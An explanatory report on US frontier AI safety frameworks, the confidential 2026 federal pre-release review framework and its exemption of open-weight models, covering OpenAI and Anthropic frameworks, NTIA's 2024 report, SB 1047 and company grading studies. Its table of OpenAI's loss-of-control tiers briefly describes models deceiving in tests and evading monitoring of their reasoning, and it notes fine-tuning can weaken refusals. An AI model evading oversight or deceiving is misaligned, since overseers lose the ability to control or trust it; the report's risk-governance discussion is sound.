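# Disclosure of frontier AI safety frameworks and the exemption of open-weight models in US policy

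## Developer frameworks, government review rules and open weights explained

A frontier AI safety framework is a written procedure for judging whether a highly capable AI model could cause severe harm and deciding what precautions it needs. Examples of severe harm include helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. In the United States, the term refers to two kinds of document. AI companies write and publish frameworks for their own models. The federal government also has a framework for examining new models before release, which it finished in August 2026 and has shown only to selected companies. The government's framework does not cover models that anyone may download. Both the secrecy and this exemption are in dispute.

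### Two documents with one name

A developer framework is a company's own document on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does about them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. A framework binds only the company that wrote it, and in the early years it was purely a promise. The current version of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is still voluntary, according to the company.

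California has since required large developers by law to publish their frameworks, which is one reason a company may now have more than one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, applies parts of that approach to the requirements of California law and a European Union code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses statutory requirements in separate documents, and both companies' documents are public.

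The review framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3(b) required several departments to work with AI developers to design a voluntary procedure. Under this procedure, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners (organisations that get the model early), and choose those partners together with the government.

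Developers don't have to take part, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for a compulsory licence. The terms presumably bind officials too, since the order makes their access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The "secret framework" in news reports is therefore the government's procedure, whereas reports that a company has "weakened its framework" refer to a public document.

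### The parts of a developer framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a useful example because it is current, fairly short and has all the usual parts. OpenAI first defines what counts as severe, which includes a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It then names four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control over the model. Three of the four have capability thresholds arranged in tiers, and each tier describes what a model could do or help someone do.

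| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equal to public resources, or material help with known attack methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | With tools, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and runs novel attacks from a high-level goal |
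| CBRN | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks; reliably evades detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Surpasses top experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

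Harmful manipulation has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk area exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Most of the loss-of-control tiers are also provisional.

Tests cannot reproduce the harm itself, so they measure a proxy. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of evaluations with scores, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a new tier. Some results can help rule out a tier, but no score establishes that a model has reached it. OpenAI looks to further evidence for that, including red-teaming, in which experts try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model, and resource-intensive evaluations by outside parties. It treats any one measurement as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools and prompting may bring out more later. The conclusion is "a holistic judgment based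 on the totality of available evidence", and the company says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold simply because it could not rule that out.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had designated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and that the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, close in meaning to Tier 3 for cyber offence. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance.

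OpenAI commits not to deploy a model while its residual risk, the risk remaining after safeguards, is above an acceptable level. These safeguards include automatic filters, human review and investigations of misuse. They can require substantial extra compute, and OpenAI's new monitoring for Astra had an overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

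A framework also covers the security of a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run and alter the model without going through the filters on the company's service. The security measures OpenAI lists are encryption, approval by more than one person, detailed logs, limits on outgoing network traffic, and outside audits.

The OpenAI document gives little detail on who decides. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and two subsidiaries carry the legal responsibility, one for the United States and one for the EU. More on how the company decides on deployment is in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy is more direct. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on each Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of its models, and on any deployment plans that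 follow from it. The board and a trust that helps to oversee the company are informed afterwards. But if a decision rests heavily on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already allow, the board and the trust must approve the report. This seems sensible, since a company under commercial pressure will find it attractive to argue that "others are doing it anyway".

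Finally, the company can amend the text. OpenAI promises to review its document at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and some of the changes are substantial. The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. A company can also be revising a threshold as a model approaches it. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the critical level.

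### What an outsider can check

Anyone who can read a developer's framework can compare versions to see which promises the developer has removed. They can also check whether the promised documents appear on time and cover every risk the framework names. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

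OpenAI's framework leaves much else undisclosed. It mentions scores fixed in advance but does not state them, so outsiders cannot tell from the framework how close a model came to a tier or whether the required scores have changed. It does not quantify "acceptable" risk. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing that justification in full. Apart from the audits, readers must take the listed security measures on trust. For EU purposes, the document is a public summary of another framework, and it does not indicate what the summary omits.

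In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance during the first year of its policy. It found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The second lapse matters more because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is, and no one could have detected the lapse by reading the policy. The public knows about both lapses because Anthropic chose to disclose them on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI considers the newer Risk Reports valuable for transparency but still largely dependent on self-reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's response as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

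### Degrees of disclosure

There are several levels of disclosure between fully public and secret. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy in full, along with earlier versions and a log of changes. It publishes its Risk Reports with some parts removed. The main reasons it gives for these redactions are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It commits to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it.

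The policy also defines a report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research, Anthropic must bring in at least one outside reviewer, who sees almost everything and comments publicly. This standard would be useful for other documents too, because it depends on what a reader can still judge rather than how many pages were published.

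Other information goes only to a regulator. OpenAI commits to reporting certain safety incidents to the authorities within legal deadlines, but its framework includes no commitment to publish those reports. White House staff shared the review framework even more narrowly, going through it with invited companies on 4 August 2026. Companies that were not invited did not know what it contained.

Section 3(a) of the executive order calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Officials share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to ask to find out whether its model is covered.

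The order does not classify the review framework itself, but this does not mean that the government has to publish it. Classification limits information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Unclassified information is free of those restrictions, but there is no general duty to make it public. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that many observers expected to see the details because the framework was unclassified. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

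Anyone may request unclassified records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but agencies can withhold material covered by the act's exemptions, including those for trade secrets and internal deliberations. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit that published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), requested the review framework in August and sued on 1 September. Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the group then received 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out.

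### Open-weight and closed models

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not publish. Users send requests to a service that the developer or its partners run. Because every request passes through that service, after release the developer can still monitor use, refuse requests, patch weaknesses and withdraw the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned safeguards in four layers. Access controls would set how strict the safeguards were for each group of users. Filters would check requests and answers in real time, and could stop an answer partway through. A slower system would then check the text that got through for threats, with a small, cheap model passing anything suspicious to a stronger one. Finally, if Anthropic found a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, it would retrain its filters or, if that took too long, change the model's standing instructions.

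An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer does not see their requests. Filters around the model are separate software that users can leave out. Before release, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can weaken the refusals with further training. The developer may publish a corrected version, which users do not have to install. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a court might enforce it against a known offender, but the model still works for anyone who ignores the terms.

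A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can take down the download page, but existing copies work as well as the original and run without any contact with the developer. The theft of a closed model's weights is equally irreversible, which is why developer frameworks address security. Withdrawing a closed model stops further use through the developer's service, but it does not repair harm already done. The permanence of open weights is also a large part of their appeal to users. A business or researcher with a downloaded model can keep data in-house, and no company can change the model or take it away.

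OpenAI prefers to handle manipulation by monitoring after release, which makes sense for a closed model but has no equivalent for a model that people run themselves. A bad test result can keep an open-weight model out of circulation only if it comes before release. Yet the review framework, which exists to examine models before release, defines a covered frontier model as closed-source, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

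People often call open-weight models "open source", as Axios does, but they are only loosely comparable to open-source software. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code. A developer can release them while withholding the training data and the code that produced them, and some licences restrict what users may do. Anyone can adapt such a model, but few could rebuild it from scratch. Programmers can look for flaws in open-source software by reading the code, but to learn whether a downloaded model can help design a pathogen, someone has to run and test it, and the results of such tests are uncertain.

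## 2023 and 2024: voluntary promises and the first decisions on open weights

In July 2023, the White House secured its first promises of disclosure from AI companies. No developer had yet published a safety framework, and the companies promised reports on individual models. President Biden later ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government in confidence, and asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised to publish frameworks as well.

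### The White House commitments of July 2023

Several companies accepted the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The sixth was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Companies now usually call these reports system cards or model cards. Each report should include the company's safety evaluations, important limits on the model's performance, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The first commitment also required companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, so they had already promised to publish some of what later went into safety frameworks.

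The one explicit exception was that companies had to include evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that these were "responsible to publicly disclose". This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. But the company decided what was responsible and did not have to say that it had left anything out, so a reader could not distinguish a dangerous result the company withheld from a test it never ran.

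The limits on scope were probably more important. The promise applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2. It is unclear whether the frontier stayed where it was in July 2023 or moved with each new release. If it stayed, the promise soon covered almost every serious model. If it moved, a company releasing the second-best model in the world did not have to publish a report, and neither did most developers of open-weight models, which have usually trailed the best closed ones. Either way, a company could use a powerful model internally without publishing anything about it.

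The companies also agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" against theft and insider threats, but they remained free to release weights deliberately. They intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The document contains no penalties and no procedure for checking compliance. The White House called it a first step towards binding obligations.

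### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 companies to sign included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, China's Zhipu.ai, and two companies well known for open-weight models, Meta and Mistral AI. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to show how they were meeting the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Companies that had already published a framework did not have to publish another, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

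The commitments specify much of what a framework should contain. A company must set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must also describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments help outsiders somewhat by requiring that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Their definition of frontier AI is broader than the White House wording because it includes models that only match the most advanced ones.

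In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency about how they implement the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The 2023 promise to publish reports had no stated exception for commercial secrecy, and under the new one each company does the weighing itself. Companies should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

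The exceptions cover transparency about implementation but not the promise to publish a framework by the summit. A company that had published a framework could therefore cite paragraph VII to defend withholding its test results, but no exception excused a company for missing the February 2025 deadline. Signatories could change their approach later if they explained the changes publicly.

The same promises applied to open-weight and closed models. One was to assess risks throughout a model's life, but a developer has few ways to reduce those risks once the weights are public.

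### Confidential reports to the government

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register (2023) published two days later, took a different route. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The reports had to cover three subjects:

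- training under way or planned, and how the company protected it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, along with the measures taken in response.

Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the third item had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

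The order set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold for an ordinary model, and it would take longer in practice. The threshold depended only on computing power, and developers who planned to release their weights were not exempt from reporting.

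The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required quarterly reports on the past three months and on plans for the next six. Commerce would have treated everything submitted as confidential. A company could withhold a dangerous test result from the public under the White House commitments and still have to give it to officials. This arrangement was sensible for safety, but it gave the public no way to check either the company or the government.

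Critics objected to the use of a defence statute. On the day the survey went out, the AFP Foundation sued under FOIA for records explaining why the administration had invoked emergency powers, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024). The foundation argued that the order claimed a new power over companies that might have no contract with the government. Protect Democracy also used FOIA in 2026 to seek the review framework.

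Commerce argued that military equipment and cybersecurity products would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were available, reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This argument is fairly convincing for models that the armed forces or their suppliers will use, but weaker as a basis for general oversight of public safety, which was plainly part of the order's purpose.

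President Trump rescinded Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The rescission removed the instruction behind Commerce's reporting requirement. It left the Defense Production Act in place, along with the companies' promises, which had never depended on the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's 2026 order resemble those in Order 14110.

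### The federal question about open weights

Order 14110 left open whether developers should be free to release the weights of powerful models. Section 4.6 cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks, the benefits and possible rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce agency, requested comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

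The order defined a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters (weights), and NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion as outside its remit. But Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, already outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, and some biological design tools were even smaller. NTIA therefore recommended that officials also consider training data, measured capabilities, the kinds of information a model handles, and how many people use it.

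NTIA asked what risks open weights add to those that already exist. It counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models. The risk also had to be greater than that from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines, and it had to go beyond the risk from open-weight models already in circulation. NTIA considered this last condition most relevant to proposals to restrict weights, because banning the next release does not affect the copies people already have.

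### A worked example of marginal risk

Suppose a developer is about to release the weights of a new model. Testers remove the model's safeguards and ask novices to use it to plan a dangerous biological procedure, and 30 percent succeed. The testers then repeat the trial with other tools. The figures in this example are invented.

| What the novices use instead | Success rate | What the new model adds |
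|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10% | 20 percentage points |
| A closed model with working safeguards | 12% | 18 points |
| The best open-weight model already released | 25% | 5 points |
| A closed model they have jailbroken | 28% | 2 points |

Someone who favours restriction can correctly say that the new model triples the success rate, and an opponent can correctly say that it adds 2 points to what people can already do, because they are using different baselines. Under NTIA's conditions, a risk has to exceed all of the alternatives, so only the smallest difference counts and the release looks almost harmless.

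The choice of baseline depends partly on facts testers can investigate. The 28 percent figure matters only if ordinary novices can find a jailbreak and the company does not fix it. If the company blocks the jailbreak a month later, that baseline falls to 12 percent. The older open-weight model then becomes the strongest alternative, and the new release adds 5 points. Nobody can patch the older model in the same way, so its baseline remains at 25 percent.

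Comparing each model with earlier releases can also miss how small increases in risk add up. If five open-weight models are released one after another and each adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, the rate rises from 10 to 35 percent. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. But its three conditions do not track the cumulative increase, so a government using them would also need a fixed level of danger at which it acts, however small the latest increase.

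Another baseline is what other developers will do next. If a foreign company is about to release an equivalent model, an American restriction may only delay access by a few months. NTIA noted that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not impose similar limits. This is a serious argument against acting alone, but it depends on predicting what rivals will do, and any developer could use it to justify releasing a model first.

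### NTIA's finding

NTIA found that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It expected that future models might, especially if developers trained them on specialised data or improved their multi-step reasoning. It added that information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

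The evidence on cyberattacks was less clear. Attackers could adapt an open-weight model to phish, write malware or search for software flaws, at far less cost than training their own. But free hacking tools already existed, and criminals might see little reason to change methods that worked. NTIA thought open-weight models might add most to phishing and other ways of deceiving people in the near term. Defenders could also adapt these models to detect threats without sending sensitive data to another company.

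NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions "at this time" or to rule them out for the future. A ban could slow safety research outside the large companies, push developers and investment abroad, and raise First Amendment questions, since some commenters argued that publishing weights is protected speech. Without open-weight models to study, researchers would also find it harder to gather the missing evidence.

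Most research on model capabilities used models that developers had already released, and NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious danger might emerge only after the weights were public and could not be recalled. The decision not to restrict weights therefore depended heavily on whether the government could anticipate dangerous capabilities.

### The monitoring plan

NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The best warning would come from closed models, because open-weight models tend to reach the same capabilities months or years later. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". If a closed model became able to design a dangerous pathogen in January and open-weight models could do so by July, officials would have six months to prepare. They could measure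 the gap by repeatedly testing both kinds of model on the same difficult tasks.

The plan also called for audits of leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. NTIA recommended that the government work out which powerful models should be tested before their developers released the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. The 2026 review framework, by contrast, leaves out open-weight models, and officials have not published its terms.

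In a sample case in an appendix, officials track how much expertise a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to an average adult's knowledge, and how hard the materials are to obtain. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, officials should consider limiting either the models or the materials. If the law heavily regulates the materials, officials need not act until a hobbyist or someone with a bachelor's degree could make the weapon. The only option listed at that point is to restrict open weights and access to closed models of the same class.

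NTIA offered the grid as an illustration, not a policy proposal. Still, the grid avoids the cumulative problem in the worked example because its thresholds describe what a person can do with a model rather than how much the latest release added. NTIA admitted a more practical weakness in the plan, which was that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond effectively.

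### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, passed at the end of August. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The state's attorney general would have had access to the full text. From 2026, the developer would also have had to get a yearly independent audit and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

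Developers of open-weight models opposed the bill, and much of the conflict stemmed from how it treated copies. Its term "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of a model and a copy combined with other software. A developer had to be able to shut down its own model and the copies it controlled, but only those copies, and had to report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. The final text did not require anyone to shut down a model running on a stranger's computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described the shutdown duty as covering models that companies "directly control".

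The duty of care had no such limit. Before release, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Its testing had to account for later modifications, which the bill defined to include the removal of safeguards, so the developer of an open-weight model in effect had to assess the model as a malicious user might modify it.

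The bill's wording on fine-tuned copies was confusing. It listed copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million, which, read literally, left out the cheap fine-tuning that most users do. But the original developer still had to test for the effects of fine-tuning, and a person who spent less than $10 million on it did not become a "developer" with their own duties. The company that first released a model was therefore mainly responsible for preventing misuse of cheaply altered copies.

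A licence could not shift that responsibility, because the bill voided contract terms that made users take on liability in return for access. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that barely qualified, the maximum penalties were about $10 million and $30 million, and the state could also seek damages.

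Open-weight developers had good reason to worry about this. Because they cannot monitor users or block misuse after release, they would have had to show reasonable care almost entirely before release, and NTIA had just found that nobody understood well which safeguards would survive in public weights. For a truly dangerous model, reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. Supporters could reply that this was the right result, and that the standard required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for every misuse. If NTIA was right about the models of 2024, the bill would probably not have stopped their release, although developers would still have had to risk their own money on that judgement.

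The bill also had its own version of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A developer could argue that the same information was available in a library or through a search engine, but not that a rival's covered model also provided it. For harmful information at least, developers therefore could not use earlier model releases to justify new ones.

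### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

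If small models can be dangerous, the law should cover more of them, whereas the objection about basic functions suggests that it should require less of large ones. The first objection is close to NTIA's warning that computing power and parameter counts become outdated as measures of capability. The second is harder to apply to the harms in the bill, because a model that can help design a biological weapon is dangerous wherever someone can question it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot know in advance where that will be.

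In his veto message, Newsom still agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. The following year he signed SB 53, which required large developers to publish their frameworks. He did not mention open-source or open-weight models in the veto message, so it does not show whether he thought a developer should be responsible for copies that it cannot recall.

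## How well developers kept their promises to publish, 2024 to 2026

By 2026, the leading American developers had all published a safety framework, and they usually published a report with each major model. It is harder to tell what these documents commit a company to and whether the company does what they describe. Several groups of researchers have graded companies using public evidence. A few outside investigators have also seen internal evidence, on terms the companies accepted.

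### What the grades measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored every company that signed the 2023 commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers disclose about their models, from training data to economic impact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a research group that works on AI risk management, graded the text of developers' frameworks. A panel of experts graded companies' overall safety practices for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI.

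| Study | What it covered | Evidence and raters | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no items | Companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024; two researchers scored separately, then settled disagreements with the others | Average 53%; OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, scored out of 100 | Reports that companies submitted, or information the researchers gathered for six that they had to look up themselves | Average 41; IBM 95, xAI and Midjourney 14 |
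| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | The frameworks alone; two researchers scored, two more reviewed | Median 18%; Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Public material and a company survey, up to 3 June 2026; seven experts graded | Anthropic C+; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed |

Wang and colleagues took their 30 items word for word from the White House text. A company got a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what the item described, so a zero may mean the company kept a promise without saying so. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and some secrecy about them is sensible. But at least one company had documented each of the three security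 items, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

The promise to publish reports differs in that a company breaks it by publishing nothing. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to advertise anyway, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. OpenAI had the highest total score but missed two of the seven reporting items, those on its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

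Some of the points in this study were easy to earn. The average score for watermarking and related measures was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because of its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Readers also cannot tell from the scores which practices the companies would have adopted without the promises.

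The transparency index is less favourable. Its average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, almost back to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall may come from changes in method, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Some earlier disclosures also stopped. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

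Disclosure had risen in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company that the researchers had also scored in 2023 published something new. Companies therefore had no strong reason for some of their secrecy in 2023, since they disclosed the information when asked.

Many of the index's indicators, such as those on data sources and energy use, have little to do with severe risks, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean its models are safe. The indicators on testing are more relevant to safety. Companies published many test results but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap makes a test score a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

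Developers that released their models' weights were not always open about other information. Among developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

Stelling and colleagues set a much higher standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and expected low scores from such a young field. They calculated that a company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. That is probably a fairer target, since each of those practices is already in at least one company's framework.

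This study's scores measure the quality of companies' documents, not their conduct. xAI and Anthropic both got 21 percent for risk analysis, although xAI had released a major model without the report it had promised. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which assessed a wider range of conduct, had given DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third.

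The AI Safety Index comes closest to grading conduct, because its experts also considered safety tests, current harms and company governance. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so readers cannot see where the experts disagreed. Several of the experts also campaign for stricter controls on AI. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify that any particular model is safe in use.

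The index shows that a company can be fairly open about a safety problem it hasn't solved. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the grades, Anthropic got the highest grade for sharing information, a B+, but no company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control.

### Missing and late documents

Stelling and colleagues listed six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but still had no public framework after the February 2025 deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish one. Both release open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are out, and their customers and the public had no framework to consult before those releases. DeepSeek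 and Alibaba had no framework either, but they had never signed the commitments.

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, about three weeks after it released the model to the public on 25 March 2025. Google said that the first release was experimental and that a card would come with general availability. This is a weak excuse, since people were already using the model and the White House commitments made no exception for experimental releases.

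xAI's delays mattered more. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline in May for a final version. In July, it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The card and the final framework both came in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. The final version left them out. By the time xAI had a finished framework, the thresholds its newest model had crossed were gone.

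### Text too vague to test

In Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to assess whether their models had breached them. Most frameworks are too vague for an outsider to check such an assessment. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

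Most frameworks also avoid committing the company to a response by using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses. Google DeepMind listed risks in detail but lost marks for similar wording, because it wrote that parts of its approach "may be updated if deemed necessary".

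The White House commitments had the same problem. Wang and colleagues' two raters initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the researchers named ambiguous wording as a main reason. For example, the raters had to decide for themselves what a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" required. They decided that a company had to name such a team and give it adequate resources or authority.

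Vague language has a reasonable defence. Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well, and a company that commits to the wrong test may do pointless work or miss a real danger. Detailed promises can also create legal liability. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be practical, but they think liability is part of what makes a promise worth having.

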